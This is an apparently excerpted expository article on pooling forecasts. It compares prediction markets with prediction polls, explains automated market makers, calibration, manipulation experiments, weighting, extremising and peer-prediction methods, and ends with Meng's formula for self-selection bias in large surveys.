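Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, and questions in the project as a whole stayed open for 110 days on average, so each person forecast roughly once every three weeks. If 200 people each return that often but at different times, the pool still gets nine or ten new forecasts a day without anyone sharing continuously. An organiser needs enough of them to respond soon after important news, but doesn't need everybody to keep watching.

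The best schedule also depends on how information arrives. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to clinical trials, which publish data in a few highly informative steps, or to professional sport, where one event can change a whole season. For a drug trial, one round of forecasts after each data release should be nearly as good as weekly rounds, since people would have little reason to change their minds in between. But 92% of the project's questions were about whether something would happen by a deadline, and on these people should lower their forecasts as weeks pass without news. An organiser could make part of this adjustment by formula, but only by assuming that the event is about equally likely at any time, which is wrong for something like a scheduled vote.

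A single round is enough when the quantity is fixed, like the ox's weight, or when someone will act on the forecast straight away and won't need a later one. It is also enough when people can learn little before the outcome, as with a lottery. For most questions about politics or economics that stay open for months, one round would miss much of what people learn in the meantime, and the loss would be greatest in the final weeks. In prediction markets, traders choose when to trade, and the price can change with every trade.

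## Are markets that trade continuously more accurate than polls?

A prediction market can keep a pooled forecast current even if most contributors never come back. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents corresponds to a probability of about 62%. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can buy, which raises it. In experiments, markets have not been more accurate overall than prediction polls that combine people's answers with a good formula. Markets can react to news faster, but only on questions that attract enough traders.

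### How a price forms

The largest markets use a continuous double auction, in which buyers post the highest price they will pay, sellers post the lowest price they will accept, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Suppose the best offer to buy is at 58 cents, and people are offering to sell at 61, 64 and 70 cents. If news then makes the event 68% likely, the first trader to notice can buy everything on sale at 61 and 64 cents, which leaves the latest price at 64. One person can therefore move the pooled forecast within seconds. On Metaculus, about ten people out of a hundred would have to update their forecasts to change the pooled forecast substantially.

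A market that matches buyers with sellers works badly when few people trade. If the best offer to buy is at 40 cents and the best offer to sell is at 75, a trader who believes the chance is 60% has nobody to trade with, and the latest price may be weeks old.

The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule to solve this problem. Traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, each of which pays $1 if it turns out right, then:

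price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A purchase costs the amount it adds to b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold. The operator chooses b, and a larger b means each purchase moves the price less.

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trade costs the change in b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)) dollars, where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold and b is a constant that sets how far each trade moves the price. If b is 100 and no shares have been sold, the Yes price is 50 cents and the formula gives 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. Buying 50 Yes shares raises the result to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the shares cost about $28, an average of 56 cents each. The new price is e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about 62 cents. Each Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, so the buyer makes about $22 if it does and loses about $28 if it doesn't.

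A trader who believes the chance is 62% does best to stop buying when the price reaches 62 cents, because the next share would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth. The rule therefore rewards people for moving the price to the probability they believe, much as the Brier score rewards them for stating it. The operator pays for this reward and, with b at 100, can lose at most 100 × ln 2, about $69, on a question. This happens if traders push the price all the way to the right answer.

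### Markets against polls

In theory, markets "should 'always win'" because they are the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows, Philip Tetlock told Penn Today (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). The Good Judgment Project tested this by randomly assigning people to a market or a poll. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the first two seasons of that test, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Some traded in a continuous double auction, and others gave probabilities in a poll, either alone or in teams.

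Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and more accurate forecasters, and recalibrated the result. A market does some of this weighting automatically, since the latest trades set the price and people who bet more move it further. This may be why it beat the simple mean. The team polls' advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions.

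The project later tried an automated market maker. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared such markets with team polls on 136 questions in the tournament's fourth season. They ran each system with a crowd of ordinary forecasters and a crowd of elite forecasters (the project's superforecasters). The table gives average Brier scores on the doubled scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
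|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, refined formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Who made the forecasts mattered more than whether a market or a poll collected them. The gap between markets and refined polls could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The 122 elite traders beat the 404 ordinary ones by a much larger margin. A simple mean of elite forecasts also beat the best formula for combining ordinary ones, even when the researchers used only two elite teams, or 24 to 28 people.

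The elite poll's small lead may overstate the advantage of polls over markets. The researchers assigned ordinary forecasters to systems mostly at random, but they let established elite forecasters choose, and 85 of 107 chose the polls. The refined formula also pushed the poll's forecasts away from 50%, and doing the same to the elite market's prices improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161.

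These comparisons measure how accurate markets are when checked once a day, so they provide little evidence about the value of continuous trading. The project recorded each market's price daily at midnight Pacific time, and it also combined the poll forecasts once a day. A market that reacted to news within minutes therefore scored no better than a poll that caught up by midnight.

Prices also leave out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than prices alone. Traders who have run out of money, or who agree with the current price, don't reveal their opinions by trading.

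### Which market design works better

In its third season, the project also compared the two market designs by randomly assigning 1,343 people to either an order-matching market or one with an automated market maker. Across 147 questions, the market with the automated market maker was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the order-matching market, a difference of 14% (p = 0.024). Activity was similar in the two markets, with medians of 74 and 80 traders per question and an average of about 300 orders per question.

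The two designs were about equally accurate on questions that many people traded. The order-matching market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, though the number of traders was only weakly correlated with the gap in accuracy (0.17). It also did worse early in a question's life, and the two were almost tied just before questions resolved. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people prefer to spend their time and play money on questions that will pay out soon. In an order-matching market, having few offers on a question then discourages others from trading on it.

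The difference in market design probably explains why *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found polls more accurate while the later comparison found a near tie. The earlier study used order matching, and the later one used an automated market maker. In a laboratory experiment, Healy and colleagues (2010) also found that an iterated poll in the style of the Delphi method did better than order-matching markets when there were few traders and the information was complex.

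### Who makes the price accurate?

In a market, unlike in an average, a few people can set the result. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung (2026) studied how much this matters on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. Their data covered 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.8 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. In an article about the work, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram says that about 3% of accounts consistently make profits and are responsible for most of the movement of prices to the right level.

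Profit alone is poor evidence of skill. If 1.72 million people each made ten even-odds bets at random, about 1,700 would win all ten. The researchers therefore compared each account's results with 10,000 simulations in which its trading was random, and counted a trader as skilled only if chance could not plausibly explain the gains. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) lists the other groups as market makers, who make offers for others to accept; winners and losers whose results could be luck; and people who lose consistently.

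Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, according to The Jerusalem Post. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Of the accounts that had looked skilled, 44% still looked skilled on new data, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. The test on new data matters because the first test is partly circular, since anyone who made a large profit must have bought when prices were too low or sold when they were too high. Skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next price movement, which is harder to explain by luck.

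Skill was also hard to tell from luck in the Good Judgment Project's markets. The correlation between people's rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.20 in markets and 0.38 in polls. One large bet can decide a trader's season, while a single question has a limited effect on a poll forecaster's score. Still, when the project moved the very best traders to polls, they did as well as poll forecasters newly promoted to elite status.

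Gomez-Cram concludes that accuracy comes from an informed minority rather than from the wisdom of the crowd. The other traders generate most of the volume without improving accuracy, and the informed minority profits from their losses. But that minority is 3% of 1.72 million accounts, or more than 50,000, and the finding is little help in estimating how many of them are needed on any one question.

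A common reply is that skilled traders need unskilled ones. Aaron Brown makes this argument in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, drawing on a 1986 lecture by the economist Fischer Black. Two people with the same information have no reason to trade with each other, so a market needs "noise traders", who think they know something but don't. Their losses pay informed traders to find things out.

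The statistics blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* quotes a fuller version of the argument by Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish. They divide traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who want to profit from better analysis. Savers avoid prediction markets because the average trader loses money after fees, whereas shareholders as a group can expect to gain. Most gamblers want a quick result. Without either group, sharps can trade only with each other, and each must worry that the other trader knows more.

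*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyses 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, and finds that traders buy too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly settle No. Their losses offset what market makers lose to better-informed traders, so the market makers can keep offering fairly good prices.

Noise traders can also push prices away from the truth, and *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that a small market without them might therefore perform better. The Good Judgment Project's elite market had hardly any unskilled traders, and it beat the ordinary market by 20%. Skilled traders still need someone to profit from, but an operator's subsidy can replace the losses of noise traders. In the elite market, the automated market maker was always available to trade with and took those losses instead.

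### Does a price of 70 cents mean 70%?

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Averaged over many subjects, the forecasts were roughly calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the study also found systematic errors within some important subjects. As with Brier's rain forecasts, calibration alone doesn't make prices useful. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a market that priced every team at 50% would be perfectly calibrated on sports without draws.

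In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) looked for such errors by subject and by time left, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le converted each price into odds and estimated the power to which those odds must be raised to match what happened. A power of 1 means prices need no correction. Above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and below 1 they are too extreme. The table gives some of the estimates for Kalshi.

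| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours left | 2–7 days left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

A political contract at 70 cents has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With less than a week left, raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives about 4.7 to 1, a probability of roughly 82%. The same price on a weather contract in its last hour corresponds to about 64%. Both calculations leave out a smaller correction for whether prices are too high or too low overall. Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, so this error isn't specific to one company's rules.

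In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that prices in over 300,000 Kalshi contracts were too close to 50%, which made unlikely events look likelier than they were. Prices became more accurate as closing time approached, but cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even.

Prices of contracts with months to run may be inaccurate partly because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose an event a year away has a 97% chance of happening and the Yes contract costs 93 cents. Buying it would earn about 4% on average, little more than a savings account might pay, so few people bother to correct the price. That can't explain errors in political prices on the last day, but limits on how much each person may bet could matter there. Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*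 that traders' politics didn't bias prices in the markets they studied, even though the traders were unlike the voters. However, traders' positions followed party more closely on a site with a limit of $850 per contract.

Le's estimates are less precise than a sample of 353 million trades would normally allow, because one election can settle hundreds of contracts at once. Le calculates that about half of the raw variation in the powers is noise. Political prices are still too cautious after adjusting for this noise.

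### Company earnings and economic data

Markets have also been compared with professional analysts. In September 2025 Polymarket began offering contracts on whether a company's earnings per share would beat the average analyst forecast, fixed when the contract opened. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, examined the first 299 of these contracts. Prices predicted the result correctly 77% of the time on the day before the announcement and 68% a week before. Forecasts that analysts issued while a contract was open predicted it correctly 62% of the time.

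That comparison overstates the market's skill, because 74% of the companies beat the forecast. Someone who answered "beat" every time would have done better than the market a week ahead and almost as well on the last day. Traders could do well just by knowing that analysts tend to set forecasts companies can beat, a habit researchers often attribute to a wish to please managers. The market did add some information. Earnings surprises measured against analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation in share price reactions, those measured against the market's forecasts explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%.

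These contracts could be traded around the clock, but the price for the average company changed in only 6% of minutes, 41% of hours and 92% of days. Continuous trading therefore produced a new forecast for the average company in about ten hours of each day.

On official economic figures, prediction markets mostly repeat what other sources already show. In an essay in Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company points out that futures markets and professional economists already forecast interest rates and inflation. Prediction markets add speed. On 11 March 2026, after the war with Iran escalated, the *Financial Times* reported that Polymarket's odds of inflation at or above 2.8% had risen above 90%, when economists' revised forecasts might have been months away.

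### Errors that trading leaves in place

Traders can correct a price only if some of them have better information. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, many users open markets on their own goals, such as whether they will go to the gym three times in a week. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 such markets. Users met their goals 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Part of this difference arose because the two kinds of market ended at different prices. Among markets at the same price, it was 2.2 points.

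The optimism came from the other traders. Most of these markets opened at 50%, and the overestimate appeared within a day of trading, even when the person the question was about never traded. On outside events, traders quickly pushed prices down towards how often such events usually happen. They didn't do this for questions about people's own goals, only for questions about things the person would not want, such as falling ill. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers.

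Much of the correction came late and from the one person who knew how things were going, whose orders accounted for 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. A formula based on earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that prices did not distinguish the people who would succeed from those who would not.

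Traders also treat the price as evidence, so an error in it can last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. For each market, they chose at random whether to buy enough Yes shares to raise the price by 5 points, buy enough No shares to lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

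Other traders undid part of the price change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded more in markets with more traders, more trading or a matching question on another platform. A second experiment, with a currency users could exchange for dollars, gave similar results. In the paper's model, some traders who see a price of 55% instead of 50% assume that another trader had information. People in the exchange experiments also moved towards answers they could see.

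An older experiment found the opposite. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races settle quickly and happen often, so bettors probably had a firmer idea of what the odds should be.

A lasting shift of 5 points reduces accuracy only slightly. If the price was right beforehand, the shift adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score, which is small compared with the differences between crowds in the tournament. The shift matters more to someone who wants to make a candidate look stronger. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their trades may have lasted because the trades were small enough to look plausible, so the effects of much larger trades might not last.

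### Where there are too few traders

The *Asterisk* essay tested whether markets with more trading were more accurate, using Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. More trading went with more accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no significant relationship in shorter ones. One explanation the essay offers is that a large trading volume can come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each rather than from a crowd.

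Markets with very little trading have been badly wrong. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid vaccinations and case numbers, the sort of public-health question that experts had hoped markets would answer. Each market averaged only $8,000 of trading. A contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron wave hit, and it resolved Yes.

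People also bet late, and on events they find fun. Whitaker and Mazlish found that in late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a minor match then in progress. The final week accounted for 42% of all trading on the 2020 US presidential election. A market is therefore likely to be thinnest months before an event, when the polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* had their biggest advantage.

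Subsidising an automated market maker could help, since it will trade even when nobody else does. But the $69 that the operator risks in the example above would be shared among everyone who improved the price, so it wouldn't pay for much research. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many organisations would pay enough to attract a crowd when they could hire an analyst instead. A prediction poll is cheaper to run on a neglected question, because its contributors don't need anyone to trade with.

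## Can weighting make up for weak contributors?

In a market, people who bet more have more influence on the price, but in a poll the organiser has to decide how much each answer counts. Weights can make a pooled forecast much more accurate, but the organiser needs to know who forecasts well, and this usually takes many answers from the same people. Correcting the pooled forecast without judging individuals can help as much, and it works even if each person answers only once.

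### Who improves the pool?

In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen propose weighting people by how much they improve the crowd's accuracy, instead of the more obvious measure, their own past scores. They calculate the crowd's average score over past questions with and without each person, and the difference is that person's contribution. People who made the crowd less accurate get no weight in later forecasts, and everyone else gets a weight proportional to their contribution.

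In one of their examples, nine people give an event a 20% chance, the tenth gives it 70%, and the event happens. The tenth forecast raises the mean to 25% and improves the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.56, although 70% is not an especially accurate forecast. If the other nine had said 90%, the same forecast would have lowered the mean to 88% and made the score worse by 0.004. People therefore get weight mainly for being right when most of the crowd is wrong.

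Budescu and Chen tested the rule on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They weighted only the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, about 220 of whom had a positive contribution. They calculated the weights for each question from the other 103. The table converts their results to Brier scores on the undoubled scale.

| How forecasts were pooled | Average Brier score |
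|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Plain mean of the positive contributors | 0.135 |
| Plain mean of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights by past score, best 220 only | 0.199 |
| Weights by past score, all 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the score by 28% compared with the plain mean, and about 60% of that reduction came from leaving people out. Weighting by past scores did surprisingly badly, since giving accurate people somewhat more weight shouldn't do so much damage. One possible reason is that volunteers chose their own questions, so a good raw score may only reflect easy questions.

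Some of the 103 questions used to set each weight resolved after the question being forecast, so a real organiser could not have known their outcomes in time. Budescu and Chen therefore also forecast 90 new events, recalculating the weights as each one resolved. The weighted forecast was better than the plain mean on 71 of the 90. Budescu and Chen put the improvement at 39%, but their average scores (0.121 against 0.164) imply about 26%. The weighted forecast was worse on the 16 economic questions.

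Weights can't help much if nobody in the crowd knows more than the rest. In a second test, Budescu and Chen used predictions from 93 American football fans. They turned a third of the fans into artificial experts by capping their errors at 15 points, and by the third week these experts had 90% of the weight. Among the real fans alone, contribution weights did slightly worse than a plain mean.

### What a track record takes

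About two-thirds of the 1,233 volunteers had answered fewer than ten questions, so Budescu and Chen could not give them a weight. The method worked even though 90% of people never revised a forecast, so a lack of updating was not the problem. Building a track record requires people to keep answering new questions, and those questions have to resolve.

Ten questions aren't many, since someone who is right 60% of the time has a 37% chance of getting no more than five right. The Good Judgment Project could identify its superforecasters because it had far more data. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) advises well-resourced organisers to do the same by starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%.

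Forecasting skill persists from one season to the next. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy in one season and accuracy in the next among 990 of the project's forecasters. This figure overstates the persistence of skill because they multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions that person answered. Some of the correlation therefore comes from active people staying active, which may partly explain why it is much higher than the 0.38 for poll forecasters' rankings.

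A small group of the best forecasters isn't always more accurate than the whole crowd. A Metaculus employee took the 5, 10 and up to 30 forecasters with the best reputations on each of the site's questions and compared their pooled forecast with everyone else's. The top five did worse than the rest, and the top 30 did better only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. No top group clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the people with the lowest reputations made the crowd's forecast slightly worse, perhaps because this also removed newcomers, who start with a low reputation.

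The site's own formula beat the plain crowd in most comparisons. It gives everyone some weight, gives more to people with good records, and pushes the result away from 50%. The Good Judgment Project's elite groups beat its larger crowd, but their members were selected much more strictly and updated their forecasts often.

### Judging people before the results are in

Atanasov and Himmelstein review ways to identify good forecasters when questions take years to resolve or contributors are new. One is to score people by how close their forecasts are to the pooled forecast, since the pool is usually more accurate than most of its members. This fails if contributors share an error, because those who make it get the best scores, whereas contribution weights would eventually favour those who disagreed.

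People's written reasons are another clue. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 55,463 explanations that Good Judgment Project forecasters wrote alongside their forecasts. It rated each one for sixty patterns, such as using statistics on similar past events, relying on gut feeling, or expressing extreme confidence. A formula combined the ratings into a single score.

The score correlated only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. That is partly unavoidable, because a sensible forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten. When the researchers averaged each person's scores over a season, the correlation with that person's accuracy was 0.51. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing the best from the good. In the season-to-season comparison, they predicted accuracy less well than the previous season's accuracy did (0.55 against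 0.70).

GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers applied the same formula to a separate set of forecasts from after the model's training cutoff. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

Human readers did worse than the model. Among the explanations that other forecasters had rated for usefulness, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's. Readers preferred longer explanations, but length had almost no relationship with accuracy.

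Karvetski and colleagues also used the scores to choose whose forecasts to pool, keeping ten or twenty of the first thirty on each question. Choosing people by their average score improved the mean, but the median was harder to improve on. Choosing individual forecasts by the score of the accompanying explanation helped very little. The organiser therefore needs several explanations from each person, but doesn't have to wait for that person's questions to resolve. The test slightly favoured choosing people by average score, because each average included explanations written later in the season.

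### Why an average is too timid

A weighted average can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it. This is a problem when people hold different evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone who sees it land heads once should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two people each see a different flip and both flips land heads, both will say 2/3, so any weighted average of their forecasts is also 2/3. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4.

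Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from the starting point. The usual formula replaces a pooled probability p with:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula raises the odds to the power a, as Le did to correct market prices. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. With a = 1.5, the value in one of the Good Judgment Project's pooling formulas, it becomes 78%. In the coin example, a power of about 1.58 turns 2/3 into 3/4.

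In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give a second reason, which applies even when everyone has the same evidence. Probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. If the right forecast is 95% and three people say 80%, 95% and 99%, the mean is about 91%. The median is still 95%, so it doesn't need this correction.

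Extremising backfires when people's evidence overlaps. If the two people had both seen the same flip, 2/3 would already be right, and using a = 2 would raise it to 80%, adding 0.018 to the expected Brier score. Failing to extremise when they had seen different flips would add only 0.007.

It can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because the formula treats 50% as the starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that it rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of an average forecast of 30% for an event that normally happens 20% of the time. The forecasters' evidence makes the event more likely than usual, so combining it should raise the forecast, but the formula with a = 2 lowers it to 16%. Dividing the odds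 by the base-rate odds, raising the result to the power a, and multiplying by the base-rate odds again corrects this and gives about 42%.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that, in its statistical model, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm whenever forecasters differ in how much they know, though it doesn't always help. The right size of push is harder to choose. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that it is one more number for the analyst to set, and a value that suits one set of questions may not suit the next. An organiser can estimate it from a crowd's past results without knowing who made which forecast. The method can therefore work when members come and go, as long as the new members know about as much as the old ones and their evidence overlaps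 to a similar degree.

### Which errors each method removes

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate why different methods of pooling the Good Judgment Project's forecasts worked. The model attributes forecasters' errors to three causes: bias, which is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low; noise, which is variation caused by irrelevant signals; and missing information.

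Thirty days before questions resolved, averaging untrained people's forecasts reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. Averaging also worsened the score by about 0.02, because the mean was more biased towards 50% and lost some of the individuals' information. The table shows how the other methods affected untrained people's scores.

| Method | Needs past results? | Main effect |
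|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | No | Less noise, but more bias |
| Average on a scale without end points | No | Less noise |
| Bayesian formula that estimates how much disagreement is noise | No | Less noise and bias, more information |
| Prediction market | No | Less noise and bias, and the largest gain in information |
| More weight for accurate people and frequent updaters | Yes | Mostly less noise |
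| Recalibration (extremising plus a shift up or down) | Yes | Less noise and bias, more information |

Recalibration alone was about as accurate as recalibration combined with weights for skill, more weight for recent forecasts, or both. This is encouraging for organisers whose contributors don't stay long, since recalibration doesn't depend on individual records. But it sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, probably because the formula had fitted chance patterns in earlier results. The market results come from a single season, and the breakdown depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody can observe noise directly.

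Among superforecasters, a simple average did about as well as any other method. Satopää and colleagues infer that the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise. The Bayesian formula also lost its advantage when nearly all the forecasters belonged to one team, since they had already shared their evidence. Sharing evidence can therefore partly replace the formula, so an organiser who allows it can simply average the forecasts. Extremising is more useful when forecasters are kept apart.

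### Asking what other people will say

Some methods need no past results because they ask each contributor a second question. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, asks people for their answer and for the percentage of others they expect to agree with it. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" got 40% when people expected 25%, so the method correctly picks "no". It works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also realise many others will get it wrong, whereas people who make the mistake expect most others to agree with them.

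*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) applies this idea to probabilities. Suppose everyone has seen the same ten flips of a fair coin, seven of which were heads. Each person has also seen ten private flips and gives the two samples equal weight. The private samples average 50% heads, so the mean forecast is halfway between 70% and 50%, or 60%. More contributors wouldn't help, because each would count the same seven heads.

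People's guesses about each other's forecasts reveal the error. Each person knows that the others saw the seven heads too, and assumes that the others' private flips matched their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 60% therefore expects the others to average 65%, halfway between 70% and 60%. The average guess is also 65%, 5 points above the actual mean, which shows that the shared evidence has pulled forecasts up. A method called minimal pivoting moves the mean down by the same 5 points, from 60% to 55%. An organiser who knew how much weight people gave to the shared flips could correct the mean all the way to 50%.

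Peker's own method doesn't require knowing that weight. In the example, a person's guess about the others is above 60% exactly when their own forecast is above 50%, the true value. About 83% of people would guess above 60%, so the method picks the value that 83% of forecasts exceed, which is 50%.

In an experiment with real people and coins like these, Peker's method had 30% to 50% lower error than the mean or the median. Its lead over minimal pivoting was about 7%, which could be due to chance. It worked best with more than 30 people, and on general-knowledge questions the gain was largest where people disagreed most. The coin experiment suits the method unusually well because people had one shared sample and one private one, as the method assumes. Peker's main results exclude a version of the experiment in which the private samples broke the method's assumptions.

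These methods need only one round of answers, so they suit contributors who take part once. But they correct an error only when some contributors can see others making it. If everyone trusts the same false report and expects everyone else to trust it too, their guesses about each other will match their forecasts, and the methods won't detect the error.

### The limit on pooling rules

An organiser who has only people's forecasts can't always combine them well, whatever the formula. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden assume that each extra expert's information adds less the more the organiser already has. They prove that with k experts, no rule can guarantee more than 1/k of the improvement that pooling all their information would bring. With ten experts, that is 10%, which the organiser could achieve by picking one expert's forecast at random.

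The proof relies on an unusual cryptographic scheme that splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough experts combine them. Under a stricter assumption that rules out such schemes, averaging is substantially better than picking a random expert. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), adds that the guarantee improves further if the organiser knows the experts' starting point and moves the average further from it.

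Even then, the guaranteed gain over a random expert is limited. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, argue that the limit reflects a real weakness of pooling rules and can appear in ordinary situations. Suppose three regional managers forecast how far a company's sales will exceed plan. They know their own regions will be 2 million above, 1 million below and 4 million above. All three also know of a national contract worth 3 million, so they forecast 5, 2 and 7 million. The right answer is 2 − 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 million. Adding the forecasts gives 14 million because it counts the contract three times, and the organiser can't tell from the three numbers how much to subtract.

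The organiser can solve the problem by also asking the first manager to predict the second manager's forecast. The first manager knows about the contract but nothing about the second region, so the best prediction is 3 million. Subtracting 3 million from each forecast leaves the regional figures, and adding these together with the contract, counted once, gives 8 million.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that, when experts' information consists of independent pieces shared by different groups of them, one well-chosen question per expert is enough to recover all of that information. With fewer questions, the guarantee falls in proportion, so five questions among ten experts can guarantee only half of the possible improvement. Some of the questions are hard to answer, such as what an expert thinks another expert expects her to say. The proof also assumes that the experts know how everyone's information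 arises and reason about it perfectly. The coin experiments suggest that people can do one step of this reasoning well enough to be useful, but the experiments don't test more steps.

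## How does self-selection distort a large crowd?

Weights can adjust only the answers that come in, and in most large crowds nearly everybody stays away. The missing answers do the most harm when people report on themselves. In spring 2021, two surveys with tens or hundreds of thousands of respondents overestimated how many American adults had had a first dose of a Covid vaccine, by 14 and 17 percentage points. A survey of about 1,000 people came much closer. Even if every respondent had told the truth, the two large surveys would still have been wrong, because vaccinated people were more likely to answer.

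### The error of a self-selected average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, started from a question an agency had asked him: which should it trust more, a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it? His answer rests on a formula that holds for any sample, random or not:

error of the sample mean = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation

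Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and the standard deviation measures how much answers vary across the whole population. The correlation, also across the whole population, is between a person's answer and whether they took part, coded as 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't.

The proof starts from the sample mean, which equals the average over the whole population of each person's answer times their 1 or 0, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance between answering and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1-or-0 variable is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

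Suppose 250,000 of the 255 million American adults answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split. Then f, the fraction who answer, is about 0.001, √((1 − f)/f) is about 32, and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the correlation between responding and favoring "yes" is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 32 × 0.5, or 0.08, so the survey result would be 58% "yes" instead of the true 50%.

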